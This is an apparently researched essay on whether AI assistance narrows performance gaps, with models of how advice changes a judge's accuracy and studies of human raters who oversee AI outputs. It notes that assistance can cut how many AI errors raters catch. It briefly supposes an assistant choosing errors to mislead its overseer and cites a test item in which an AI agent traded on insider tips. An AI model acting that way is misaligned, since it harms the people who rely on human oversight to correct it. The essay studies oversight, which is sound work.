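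In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), Anand and Idan found that neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who would gain from using ChatGPT. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineers, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except language models. Everyone then took an exam with one page of notes. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the other group 48%.

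Anand and Idan could predict the gain from a skill they call AI interaction competence, the ability to ask a model good questions, check its answers and refine them. Students who knew little about the subject gained more from ChatGPT than those who knew a lot, but only if they had this skill. The researchers also gave some beginners a map of which topics to study and in what order. Those beginners averaged 45%, against 38% for beginners who had only ChatGPT, and the least skilled users seemed to benefit most, though the evidence for the map was weak by the usual statistical standards. An extra hour of study a day made no difference.

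The main finding is hard to weigh because the paper is inconsistent about how the researchers measured the skill. The methods section lists it as self-assessed, but according to the results section, the researchers inferred it from students' behaviour. Also, 20 students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and only 9 dropped out of the other group, which may have distorted the comparison. The study was also small enough that it could have missed a real effect of prior knowledge.

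### Why weaker workers catch up

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that the support assistant spread the best agents' practice. It was trained on their chats, so it could show a new agent what an expert would ask a customer next, while experts mostly saw suggestions to do what they already did. Among agents who had the assistant, the similarity in meaning between what strong and weak agents wrote rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 is identical, and the weaker agents' writing changed more. Agents also seem to have learned something lasting, because when the assistant broke down, those who had followed its suggestions closely still finished chats faster than they had before they first got it.

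An assistant can also **lower the skill that a task needs**. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, call this simplification. In their model, a worker's output on a task is

$$y=\ell\,\gamma\,f(h,r)$$

where *ℓ* is the share of working time spent on the task, *γ* is how productive people are at it in general, *h* is the worker's skills and *r* is the skills the task requires. The function *f* describes how well the two match. Technology that raises *γ* helps everyone in the same proportion, which economists call augmentation. Simplification lowers *r*, and so helps the people who fell short of the old requirement.

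For example, suppose a task requires 9 points of skill and workers lose a tenth of their potential output for each point they lack. An expert with 9 points produces 100 units a day, and a novice with 4 points produces 50. If augmentation raises everyone's output by a fifth, they produce 120 and 60, so the expert still produces twice as much. If simplification instead lowers the requirement to 6 points, the novice produces 80 and the expert still produces 100. Simplification describes levelling well, but it is not separate evidence for it, because Althoff and Reichardt introduced the idea to explain experiments like the two above.

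The simplest explanation is that workers copy the AI's answers. In the model in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, workers either do a task themselves or delegate it to the technology. If a worker's own answer would be worth *s* and the AI's is worth *q*, delegating changes the result by *q* − *s*. The weakest workers therefore gain the most from delegating, while workers who are better than the AI get worse results if they delegate. This could explain why the best support agents' work got slightly worse.

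In Argentina, 64% of the people who used the assistant pasted a complete AI-written answer into their reply. Less educated people were 10 percentage points more likely to do so, while more educated people gave the assistant more specific instructions and more often mixed its text with their own. Copying probably accounts for much of the levelling in the emails, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because scores still varied a good deal among people with the assistant and the less educated group did slightly better in the later questions.

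### Which tasks narrow the gap

Roldán-Monés argues that AI helps weaker people more when they can copy its answers, and stronger people more when they must respond to someone unpredictable. It might also matter whether people can see the AI's mistakes, since a novice who can't has to take the output on trust. The five main studies differ on all of these points.

| Study | Who gained more | Could people use the AI's output as it stood? | Did they have to respond live? | Could they see the AI's errors? |
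|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Weaker agents | Yes, as a reply | Yes, with the AI's help | Often, from the customer's reaction |
| Cruces and colleagues | Less educated people | Yes, as an email | No | Partly, by checking the report |
| Roldán-Monés | Abler students | Partly, in a prepared speech | Yes | With difficulty |
| Riedl and Bogert | Stronger players, before correcting for motivation | No | Yes, without AI | It made very few |
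| Anand and Idan | People skilled at using AI | No | No, but they sat an exam later | With difficulty, for beginners |

The results best fit the explanation that AI helps weaker performers more when they can use its output unchanged. In both studies where AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger performers, people could pass on the AI's words and get credit for them. The chess players and the Texas students had to remember what they had learned and apply it later.

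Having to respond live does not distinguish the two groups of results, because support agents also worked live, though the assistant suggested replies in time for them to use. Roldán-Monés claims that the agents pasted in more than 80% of their answers, which is hard to reconcile with the 38% of suggestions that Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they followed. The debate rules also let students read their speeches from a screen, so they could have copied an opening statement. Yet scholarship students gained about as much in rhetoric as in answering their opponents, which suggests that their advantage was not limited to responding live.

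Visible errors probably matter in some tasks, but they cannot explain why stronger players appeared to get more from the chess program, which hardly ever gives bad advice. The stronger players were better at choosing which games to study.

A field experiment in Kenya supports the idea that choosing well among an AI's suggestions is a skill of its own. As Cruces and colleagues report, Otis and co-authors gave small-business owners an AI adviser. The adviser made no significant difference to average revenue or profit, but owners who had been doing well gained and those who had been doing badly lost. Owners have to decide which suggestions suit their business and then carry them out, rather than simply paste in the AI's output.

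Studies of programmers are harder to fit into this account because their results conflict even though the work is similar. Cruces and colleagues cite three field experiments by Cui and co-authors, with 4,867 developers in all, in which less experienced people gained more from a coding assistant. They also cite Daniotti and co-authors, who used data on more than 160,000 developers and found gains mainly among experienced ones. The results may differ because experiments measure what happens when researchers hand out a tool, while data on everyday work also reflect who chooses to use it and for what.

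### Larger gains and unequal pay

Even if AI narrows the performance gap between workers on a task, it does not necessarily reduce inequality between them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, citing the economist Daron Acemoglu and others, note that demand may shift towards occupations that favour higher-skill workers, even if AI helps lower-skill workers more within each job. They estimate that the software company could handle the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work. If it cut those hours, some of the agents who had improved most could lose their jobs.

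In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, Lichtinger describes research with Hosseini that found junior employment fell sharply at firms that had adopted generative AI, compared with firms that had not, while senior employment hardly changed. People also differ in how much they gain from AI when they use it by choice. According to AEI's *Who Benefits from AI?*, 52% of American AI users with a bachelor's degree told the Census Bureau that it made them more productive, against 31% of those with only a high-school diploma. These figures are self-reported, and people may misjudge their own productivity.

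Althoff and Reichardt are more optimistic. In their middle scenario for AI progress, the ratio of wages near the top to wages near the bottom falls by 24%, mostly because AI simplifies tasks. The drop shrinks to 15% once they allow for lower-skill workers finding AI harder to adopt. These model projections depend heavily on estimates of how far AI will simplify each task.

Novice raters might likewise become much more accurate without being paid more, since anyone with the assistant could do the work.

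### Producing work and judging it

A support agent has done the job when the customer's problem is solved, regardless of where the reply came from. But developers want an overseer's verdict partly to find out where an AI is wrong. If the overseer copies an assistant's verdict, developers learn only what they could have learned from the assistant directly.

Raters can also copy the assistant more easily than the Argentine participants could. The participants had to turn its output into an email that answered their boss, whereas a rater may only have to click "accurate" or "inaccurate". Assistance could therefore narrow the gap in raters' average accuracy even more than it narrowed the gap in email quality. The experts' remaining advantage would be in catching the assistant's mistakes, as in the earlier example of the 100 answers.

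An overseer's mistakes are harder to notice than mistakes in producing work. When a support agent sends a useless reply, the customer complains and the agent can try something else. A rater who approves a dangerous answer about painkillers usually hears nothing more, so she has little chance to learn when to distrust the assistant. None of the five main studies asked people to judge an AI's answers. The closest outcome they measured was the credibility of the debaters' evidence, which depended partly on telling good material from bad. Only the scholarship students improved on that measure.

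## How advice changes a judge's accuracy

How much an assistant helps a judge depends on how accurate the judge is alone, how often the assistant is right, and how well the judge can tell good advice from bad. The small model below uses invented numbers to illustrate each influence separately.

### Gains and losses from advice

Suppose a judge must decide whether an AI-written answer is acceptable. Alone, she is right with probability *p*. She forms her own view and then sees a recommendation from an assistant that is right with probability *a*. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so her own view is no more likely to be wrong when the assistant is wrong.

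There are only two possible verdicts, so if both are right or both are wrong, they agree and the advice changes nothing. That leaves two cases:

- She is wrong and the assistant is right, which happens with probability *a*(1 − *p*). She adopts the advice with probability *h* and so corrects her mistake.
- She is right and the assistant is wrong, which happens with probability (1 − *a*)*p*. She adopts the advice with probability *f* and so spoils a correct verdict.

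Her accuracy therefore changes by

$$G = a\,h\,(1-p) - (1-a)\,f\,p$$

Researchers measure the same two habits in experiments. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls *h* "relative AI-reliance" and 1 − *f* "relative self-reliance".

If every judge had the same *h* and *f*, weaker judges would gain more, so stronger judges can gain more only if they have a higher *h* or a lower *f*. Each extra point of unaided accuracy lowers the gain by *ah* + (1 − *a*)*f* points, because a more accurate judge makes fewer mistakes that good advice could correct and reaches more correct verdicts that bad advice could overturn.

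A judge who cannot tell good advice from bad adopts both at the same rate, *r*. The formula then shrinks to

$$G = r\,(a-p)$$

If an assistant is right 85% of the time and judges copy its answer 60% of the time, a judge who scores 55% alone gains 18 points, one who scores 80% gains 3, and one who scores 95% loses 6. The gap between the weakest and strongest judges shrinks from 40 points to 16, even though none of them assesses whether the advice is right.

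### A weak judge and a strong one

Now suppose the weak judge scores 55% alone and adopts 60% of the advice that contradicts her, whether it is correct or wrong. The strong judge scores 80% alone and adopts 80% of the correct advice that contradicts her but 20% of the wrong advice. If the assistant is 85% accurate, correct advice adds 0.85 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 13.6 points, to the strong judge's accuracy, and wrong advice subtracts 0.15 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 2.4 points.

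| Assistant's accuracy | Weak judge's gain | Strong judge's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | +18.0 points | +11.2 points |
| 61% | +3.6 points | +3.5 points |
| 50% | −3.0 points | 0 |

When the assistant is right more than about 61% of the time, its advice helps the weak judge more than the strong one. Below that, the strong judge does better because she can ignore most of the bad advice. An assistant that is right 85% of the time overall may be right only half the time on the hardest questions, so it could narrow the gap between judges on average but widen it on the questions that most need checking.

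For oversight, the correction rate matters as well as average accuracy. A judge who is right on a share *p* of the assistant's errors without advice stays right on only (1 − *f*)*p* of them with advice. Suppose the two judges check 1,000 answers with the 85% accurate assistant, which is wrong on 150.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 55% | 80% |
| Accuracy with advice | 73% | 91.2% |
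| Correction rate alone | 55% | 80% |
| Correction rate with advice | 22% | 64% |
| Assistant's errors put right, with advice | 33 | 96 |
| Assistant's right answers wrongly rejected | 153 | 34 |

Both judges become more accurate overall, but both correct fewer of the assistant's errors. In this model, a recommendation cannot raise the correction rate, because wrong advice can only turn a right verdict into a wrong one. An assistant that also supplied evidence might raise that rate by improving the judge's own view.

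The last two rows show why only the strong judge is more accurate than the assistant. She corrects more of the assistant's errors than she introduces, while the weak judge introduces nearly five errors for each one she corrects. The weak judge would reach 85% accuracy by copying the assistant every time, but, like the novice in the earlier example, she would then correct none of its errors.

### When judge and assistant make the same mistakes

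Independent errors are unlikely in practice, because people and AI systems often find the same questions hard. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, gave safety-related questions to groups of three raters and took each group's most common answer. Without assistance, the groups were right on 62.5% of all questions but on only about 36% of those that the AI got wrong. (They also found cases where assistance raised accuracy and lowered corrections.)

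Let *p*₀ be the judge's unaided accuracy on the questions the assistant gets wrong. With independent errors, *p*₀ equals *p*. If they share mistakes, *p*₀ is lower. The gain is then

$$G = h\,(a-p) + (h-f)\,(1-a)\,p_0$$

The first term is what the judge would gain by copying advice at rate *h*, and the second is what she adds by telling good advice from bad. Shared mistakes shrink only the second term, so they reduce the gain for a judge who can tell good advice from bad but not for one who copies blindly.

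If the strong judge is right on only 50% of the assistant's errors instead of 80%, her gain at *a* = 0.85 falls from 11.2 points to 8.5, and her correction rate with advice falls from 64% to 40%. The reversal near 61% also disappears, because it depended on her being right where the assistant was wrong. An expert's high average accuracy is less useful to a developer if she and the assistant fail on the same items. An assistant that chose its errors to mislead the judge would be even worse, since it could also raise *f*.

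### Copying and discriminating

When the two invented judges disagree with the 85% accurate assistant, the weak judge follows it 60% of the time and the strong judge 55%. But the strong judge is four times as likely to accept good advice as bad. Measuring only how often people follow an AI would miss almost all of this difference. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example. If an AI is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time, their accuracy could be anywhere from 33% to 100%, depending on which recommendations they reject. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the term "appropriate reliance" for telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly.

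Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, divide a person's lost accuracy in a similar way. They compare the best score an ideal decision-maker could get from the available information with the best it could get while following the AI exactly as often as the real person did. The difference is reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Any further shortfall in the person's actual score is discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases. Telling people how accurate the AI is may reduce reliance loss, but reducing discrimination loss may require more effort on each case or better information about it.

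People seem to reject correct advice too often and also follow wrong advice too often. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with over 41,000 judgments on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI's answer differed from theirs and was right, people adopted it 34% of the time. When it differed and was wrong, they gave up their own correct answer 20% of the time.

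The first kind of disagreement made up 21% of all cases and the second 13%, so the formula gives a gain of about 4.5 points. In the data, advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 points on cases where the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points on cases where the AI was wrong, for a net gain of about 3 points across all cases. If people had copied the AI every time, they would have gained about 8 points. These people could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not well enough to make up for the good advice they rejected.

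### Ability, confidence and the use of advice

Stronger judges may not discriminate better, although the invented one does. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment that bears on this, though they mainly wanted to learn whether people know how accurate they are. They asked 732 people in the United States to estimate, from 160 photographs of faces, the probability that each person was over 21. They randomly chose 493 participants to see an AI's estimate for half of the photographs, and the rest worked alone. Participants knew that the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best. It was about as accurate as the top 6% of people working alone.

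The unassisted photographs provided two measures of each person, ability and calibration. Ability was the share of faces the person put on the correct side of 50%. Calibration was how close the person's average confidence came to that share. For example, someone who was 75% sure on average and right 75% of the time was perfectly calibrated. Almost 80% of people were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded average accuracy by 10.6 percentage points.

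The AI raised accuracy from 65.5% by 6.9 percentage points. People one standard deviation higher in ability gained 2.2 points less than equally calibrated people, while being one standard deviation better calibrated added 1.4 points to the gain at the same level of ability. People who had low ability and knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points.

The AI also narrowed the gap in predicted accuracy between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles from 5.8 points to 3.9. Caplin and colleagues estimate from a simulation that perfect calibration would have narrowed it to 2.3, because less able participants also tended to be worse calibrated. The researchers randomly assigned access to the AI but not calibration, so better-calibrated people may have differed in other ways, although the result held after controlling for scores on a reasoning test.

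In their online appendix, Caplin and colleagues separate the photographs the AI got right from those it got wrong. Access to the AI raised accuracy by 13.6 percentage points on the photographs it got right, where people working alone scored 70%, and lowered accuracy by 17.4 points on those it got wrong, where they scored 53%. In the model, these results correspond to an *h* of about 0.45 and an *f* of about 0.33.

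| Ability | Implied *h* | Implied *f* |
|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| One standard deviation above average | 0.43 | 0.34 |

The differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, but they don't suggest that abler people were better at telling good advice from bad. Abler people gained less mainly because they had fewer mistakes to fix, as the model predicts when everyone uses advice in the same way. The task may have given them little chance to judge the advice better, because a person looking at a face has little to check the AI's estimate against. A pharmacist, by contrast, can compare a claim about blood thinners with what she knows about the drugs. The experiment therefore casts doubt on the idea that abler people are always better at judging advice, but it doesn't show how specialists behave when they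 have relevant knowledge.

Overconfidence, by contrast, appears to make people keep their own answers, right or wrong. People whose confidence was one standard deviation higher relative to their accuracy gained 2.5 points less from the AI when it was right. They also seemed to lose less when it was wrong, though this could be chance. If a company taught weak raters how weak they were, they would probably defer more to a good assistant. Their average accuracy would rise, but their correction rate could fall, as it does for the weak judge who copies every time.

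In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), Martin, one of the researchers on the face experiment, looked for the same pattern among 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. AI predictions raised their average accuracy only slightly, from 90.1% to 90.6%. Radiologists who were one standard deviation more accurate without AI gained about 0.7 points less, and those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained about 0.5 points more. Martin measured both traits on different patients from those used to measure improvement, so that an unusually poor reading would not count both as low ability and as room for the AI to help.

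When Martin left calibration out, the link between low ability and larger gains narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In some smaller subgroups of radiologists, neither link was clear. The study supports the face experiment's pattern in a skilled profession, but the effects were much smaller.

Specialists also vary widely in how willing they are to accept advice. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. Some rejected half of the clots it flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them. Overall, the share they rejected fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust the AI, or they may have started copying it more.

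A person's opinion of her own skill can lower *h* even when every recommendation is sound. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave people only appropriate advice on a series of personal finance decisions. Those who considered themselves expert became less willing to accept it as the decisions went on. They accepted more advice from an AI that stayed silent on some decisions, apparently because repeatedly weighing advice against their own views was tiring. People who thought they had little expertise tended to accept less advice from that AI.

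### Skills that a tool makes more or less valuable

A single figure for unaided accuracy combines several skills, and an assistant may replace some of them while making others more useful. *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) distinguishes three skills. **Implementation skill** is how well a person turns effort into results, for example when drawing a design by hand. **Opportunity judgment** is the ability to notice that something could be improved. **Payoff judgment** is knowing what to do with a result. A doctor who has an accurate diagnosis but doesn't know how to treat the disease lacks it.

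In their model a person improves a piece of work step by step, and stops on failing to spot another opportunity. The expected net benefit of each attempt is

$$M=\pi(se;\theta)\,\alpha\,\Delta-c(e;\theta)$$

Here *π* is the chance that the attempt succeeds, *s* is implementation skill, *e* is effort, *c* is the cost of that effort, and *θ* is the quality of the tool. Payoff judgment, *α*, is the chance that the person can make use of a success, which is worth *Δ*.

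A better tool raises the chance of success or makes trying easier, and it makes extra effort less worthwhile, so people put less effort into each attempt and are still better off. If the tool substitutes for implementation skill, it is worth less to people who have more of that skill. It is always worth more to people with good opportunity judgment, because they find more chances to use it. It is worth more to people with good payoff judgment only if people succeed more often with it, which may not happen if they cut their effort too much.

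To study inequality, Agrawal and colleagues choose specific forms for *π* and *c*, which give a total value of

$$V=\Gamma\left(\frac{\alpha^2\Delta^2 s}{4}+\frac{\theta}{s}\right)$$

The multiplier *Γ* reflects opportunity judgment. If the value of later improvements is not discounted, *Γ* is the average number of opportunities the person finds. Someone with an 80% chance of spotting each next opportunity finds four on average, and someone with a 50% chance finds one.

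The tool adds *θ*/*s* to each attempt, where *s* is the person's implementation skill, so someone with half the skill gets twice the benefit. If an expert has twice a novice's skill and both find the same number of opportunities, the expert gains less in total. The expert gains more only if they find more than twice as many opportunities as the novice.

If implementation skill varies enough relative to opportunity judgment, inequality first falls and then rises as the tool improves. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that studies of AI at work have captured the early phase, while computers may have reached the later one. Their main example is the Spanish debating experiment, in which they treat marks for clarity as measures of implementation and the other marks, such as credibility, as measures of judgment. Their explanation could reconcile the two histories, but it has hardly been tested, since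 few studies measure the three skills separately.

For the pharmacist, implementation includes looking up how two drugs interact. Opportunity judgment is suspecting that an answer has omitted an interaction, and payoff judgment is knowing whether the omission is serious enough to reject the answer. A search assistant would make her memory for drug facts less valuable and her sense of what to look for more valuable.

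The model leaves out a serious danger in oversight, which is that bad advice can make a judge give up a correct verdict. It defines a better tool as one that never lowers the chance of success at a given level of effort. With the functional forms that Agrawal and colleagues use to study inequality, people succeed exactly as often with the tool as without it, and the whole gain is saved effort. That is valuable to a developer if raters use the time to check more answers, but no single verdict becomes more accurate.

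Saving effort could even do harm if a rater with an assistant stopped thinking carefully about the answer, since her own accuracy would then fall. Time limits may make this worse for some raters than for others. Bigoni and colleagues expect AI to help abler people more under tight time limits, because asking good questions and verifying the replies take time and thought. They expect less able people to catch up when time is unlimited, and have proposed an experiment to compare the two conditions.

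## Human raters with AI assistants

In the simple model of advice, an assistant recommends a verdict. Assistants can also point out flaws, collect evidence or offer several possible answers. The form of help affects whether raters still catch the assistant's mistakes.

Most experiments with AI assistants recruit raters online and report only average results, so they can't show directly whether weaker raters gain more than stronger ones. The best clue comes from a fact-checking study in which the assistant that had helped raters most stopped making a clear difference after they had improved with practice.

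### From critics to fact-checkers

The best-known early assistants were critics. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise written summaries, and the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, OpenAI researchers presented CriticGPT, which looks for bugs in AI-written code. When it found more real flaws, it also reported more false ones, so a person who could recognise the false ones would add something to its work. But according to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT outperformed individual people, and people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

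Since then, researchers have tested assistants that gather evidence, propose several answers or divide a task into parts. They have also looked for questions on which people still do better than an AI rater that is more accurate overall.

### Giving people the uncertain cases

Jain and colleagues studied fact-checking using 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three specially trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as the truth.

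Their AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model now several generations old. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotations, explained what they implied about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence.

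The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 people who rated them without assistance averaged 75.1%, and a majority vote among them reached 80.6%, so a company that had to use one source for every sentence would choose the AI.

But the AI was much less reliable when its runs disagreed with each other. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore used the human majority's verdict for these 280 sentences and the AI's for the other 1,638. This method, which they call hybridisation, got about 30 more sentences right than the AI alone and raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%.

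Routing of this kind works only if the AI's confidence predicts its accuracy well and people struggle less than the AI with the sentences where its confidence is low. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which may have slightly inflated it. But routing also beat the AI alone at a range of other cut-offs, so the gain didn't depend on that specific one.

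Routing makes an assistant harder to design. Raters see only the sentences on which the AI is least reliable, so its recommended verdicts are wrong much more often than they would be on the full set.

### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues next asked whether the AI could still help people on the 280 hard sentences, where it was less accurate than they were. They divided raters into ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked alone and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output:

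- Search results were the web pages the AI had found, with short extracts.
- Evidence was a shorter list of quotations that the AI had selected. Raters who saw it could also open the search results.
- Reasoning was the AI's explanation of how the evidence bore on each claim.
- Verdicts and confidence were the AI's conclusions and how sure it was of them.

One of the nine groups saw two opposing cases, a simple form of debate.

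Raters' overall accuracy clearly improved only when the AI showed them evidence without reasoning or a verdict, rising from 67.3% to 73.3%. (One chart in the paper gives unaided accuracy as 69.3%, but the appendix repeatedly gives 67.3%, which also fits the breakdown that follows.) On sentences where the AI's hidden verdict was right, evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. Where the verdict was wrong, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 64.0%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

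Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts were right even more often when the AI was right, at 86%. When the AI was wrong, they were right only about 45% of the time (inferred from their overall score), far below the unaided 61.5%. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so an average would have hidden serious over-reliance.

The final verdict alone did not cause statistically significant harm, but adding either a confidence score or the evidence and reasoning did. This may be because raters found a conclusion more convincing when the AI appeared to have good grounds for it. Warnings that the output could be misleading did not prevent the harm.

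Evidence can be useful even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose the AI quotes the correct amount of vitamin C in strawberries but compares it with the wrong daily allowance. A rater who sees only the quotation can still make the right comparison, but may never check the AI's comparison if shown the finished argument.

Raters also took longer when they saw evidence, perhaps because they followed the links. The extra time cannot fully explain why evidence helped, because people who saw only search results took the longest and did no better than people working alone. The AI's selection of useful quotations probably mattered.

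The case for showing raters evidence is weaker than the case against showing them everything. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of assistance with the same unaided group, so one of them could have looked helpful by chance. Relative to the uncertainty in the data, the harm from showing reasoning and verdicts was much larger than the benefit from showing evidence.

### How much evidence added to the combined system

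The ten groups were too small for reliable majority votes, so the researchers opened the evidence-only version to the whole pool of raters, and 264 took part. Individually they were right on 75.1% of the hard sentences, and their majority vote was right on 84.5%. Combining those votes with the AI's verdicts on the easier sentences gave an accuracy of 91.3%.

The combined system beat both the AI's 87.7% and the unaided human majority, which makes it a clear case of team complementarity. But it needed several raters per sentence and a rule for choosing between them and the AI, so one person with the same assistant would not have reached 91.3%.

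Practice probably accounts for a good part of the improvement from 89.3% to 91.3%, so it is hard to tell how much came from evidence. The 89.3% used ratings from the first round, when raters were new to the task, while the 91.3% used ratings from people who may have taken part before. In a later round, the combined system reached 90.3% with practised raters working alone and 90.5% with practised raters who had evidence.

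### When the raters got better

The study's most useful evidence about skill comes from the later round. By then, many raters in the pool had done more fact-checking for this study and for other teams, and unaided individual accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. About 470 people took part in each of four new experiments, one without assistance and three with different versions of the assistant.

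| On the hard sentences | Earlier round | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | 67.3% | 74.1% |
| Effect of evidence alone | +6.0 points | no clear effect |
| Effect of the AI's full output, with confidence | no clear effect | −4.1 points |

The pattern fits the model of advice, in which each extra point of unaided accuracy can reduce the gain by up to a point if people keep using advice the same way. Unaided accuracy rose by nearly seven points, which is enough to explain why the six-point gain disappeared.

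Evidence may still have helped a little. In the later round, the combined system scored 89.9% using individual ratings from people who had seen evidence and 89.7% using individual unaided ratings. That difference corresponds to a gain of one or two points on the hard sentences, which is too small for this experiment to detect reliably.

The comparison is also a limited test of whether assistance helps weaker raters more. Jain and colleagues observed one pool of raters at different times instead of randomly varying their skill, and the pool's members may have changed in other ways, for example by learning to skim the assistant's output. The researchers report averages for the pool instead of following each person, so the average could also have risen partly because weaker raters left.

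Practice also differs from specialist knowledge, so the result is better evidence about experienced and inexperienced general raters than about specialists and novices.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate if at least 80% of their ratings were right. Among raters without assistance, the bonus raised accuracy on the hard sentences only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could be chance. The effect was clearer on sentences the AI got wrong, where accuracy rose from about 61% to 67%.

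Among people who could earn the bonus, those with evidence scored 72.4%, a gain of 3.5 points instead of 6.0. This again suggests that the assistant adds less when people do better alone, but the difference between the two gains is too uncertain to confirm this. Even with the bonus, people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts relied on them too much and did much worse when the AI was wrong.

Practice and assistance may partly replace each other. Practice raised unaided accuracy on the hard sentences by about as much as evidence had, and the two gains were not additive.

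### Fewer corrections on safety tasks

Shi and colleagues tested oversight judgments beyond fact-checking, using 3,957 items from eight datasets and 416 online raters. Raters decided, for example, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, and whether an AI agent was behaving suspiciously while doing office work. The researchers compared the most common answers from unaided groups of three with those from groups using one of two assistants.

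They first measured how much people and an AI could gain from correcting each other:

$$\Omega=\Pr(\text{people right and AI wrong})$$

$$R=\Pr(\text{people wrong and AI right})$$

They call *Ω* the opportunity, because using the human answer on these items would correct the AI. They call *R* the risk, because using the human answer on those items would replace a correct verdict with a wrong one. A perfect router, which always picked a correct answer if either source had one, would score the AI's accuracy plus *Ω*.

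With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the AI, the opportunity was 12.7% of all items and the risk was 15.5%. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of items, so a perfect router would be right on 78.0%. The opportunity would have been close to zero if Sonnet and the human groups had made their mistakes on nearly the same items.

Neither the paper nor its appendices report results by rater skill. The paper does compare the human groups with Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which was slightly more accurate overall. Yet the groups corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. Gemini's mistakes overlapped more with Sonnet's than the groups' did. A company that wants to catch a particular model's errors may therefore do better with an overseer who is less accurate unaided but makes different mistakes from that model.

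The first assistant, run on Sonnet, showed raters three candidate answers in shuffled order, with a short argument for each, and hid which one it preferred. The second, run on Gemini, divided each item into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 62.5% without assistance, 61.7% with the first assistant and 64.5% with the second. Accuracy changed much more on the items the AI got wrong.

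| | Three candidate answers (Sonnet) | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Correction rate without assistance | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Correction rate with assistance | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change in accuracy where the AI was right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Sonnet was wrong on about 1,370 items. Unaided groups corrected about 500 of these errors, while groups with the three-answer assistant corrected about 280. This drop in corrections offset most, if not all, of what the assistant gained on easier items.

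In one example, an AI agent bought shares after receiving insider tips and told its manager that it had considered the tips. The report is labeled not deceptive in the answer key, because it disclosed the tips' role. All three unaided raters agreed. The assistant gave arguments for both answers, and all three assisted raters wrongly judged the report deceptive, although they were less confident than the unaided raters.

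Other results suggest that merely including a correct alternative helps little. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its candidates was right, raters who picked from the list seldom chose the right one, and on the deception dataset they did so only 11% of the time. They couldn't see the ranking, so the argument for Sonnet's preferred answer must often have seemed more convincing.

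### Why the fall may not be causal

Shi and colleagues describe these differences as observational. They collected data for the three conditions in separate studies during July and August 2026, and their records do not show that they assigned people to conditions at random. Within a dataset, each person worked in only one condition. If more careful people joined the unaided study, assistance would look worse than it was.

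The number of raters also varied widely. Eleven people made all the unaided judgments about the household robot, while 43 judged the same items with the assistant that split up the questions. Thousands of ratings from so few people can seem more precise than they are.

Another problem with the comparison between raters and the AI is that the researchers classified items by whether the AI's standalone answer was wrong, but raters did not always see that answer. On two datasets, the standalone models could search the web but the assistants could not, and on one of these, accuracy with the three-answer assistant fell by 26.3 points. Some of the lost corrections may therefore reflect unusually bad advice from an assistant without search, rather than raters copying the standalone AI's mistakes.

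Still, a weaker set of raters is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Weaker raters would normally do worse whether the AI was right or wrong. The assisted groups did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, as one would expect if the assistants had shifted the raters' answers towards the AI's.

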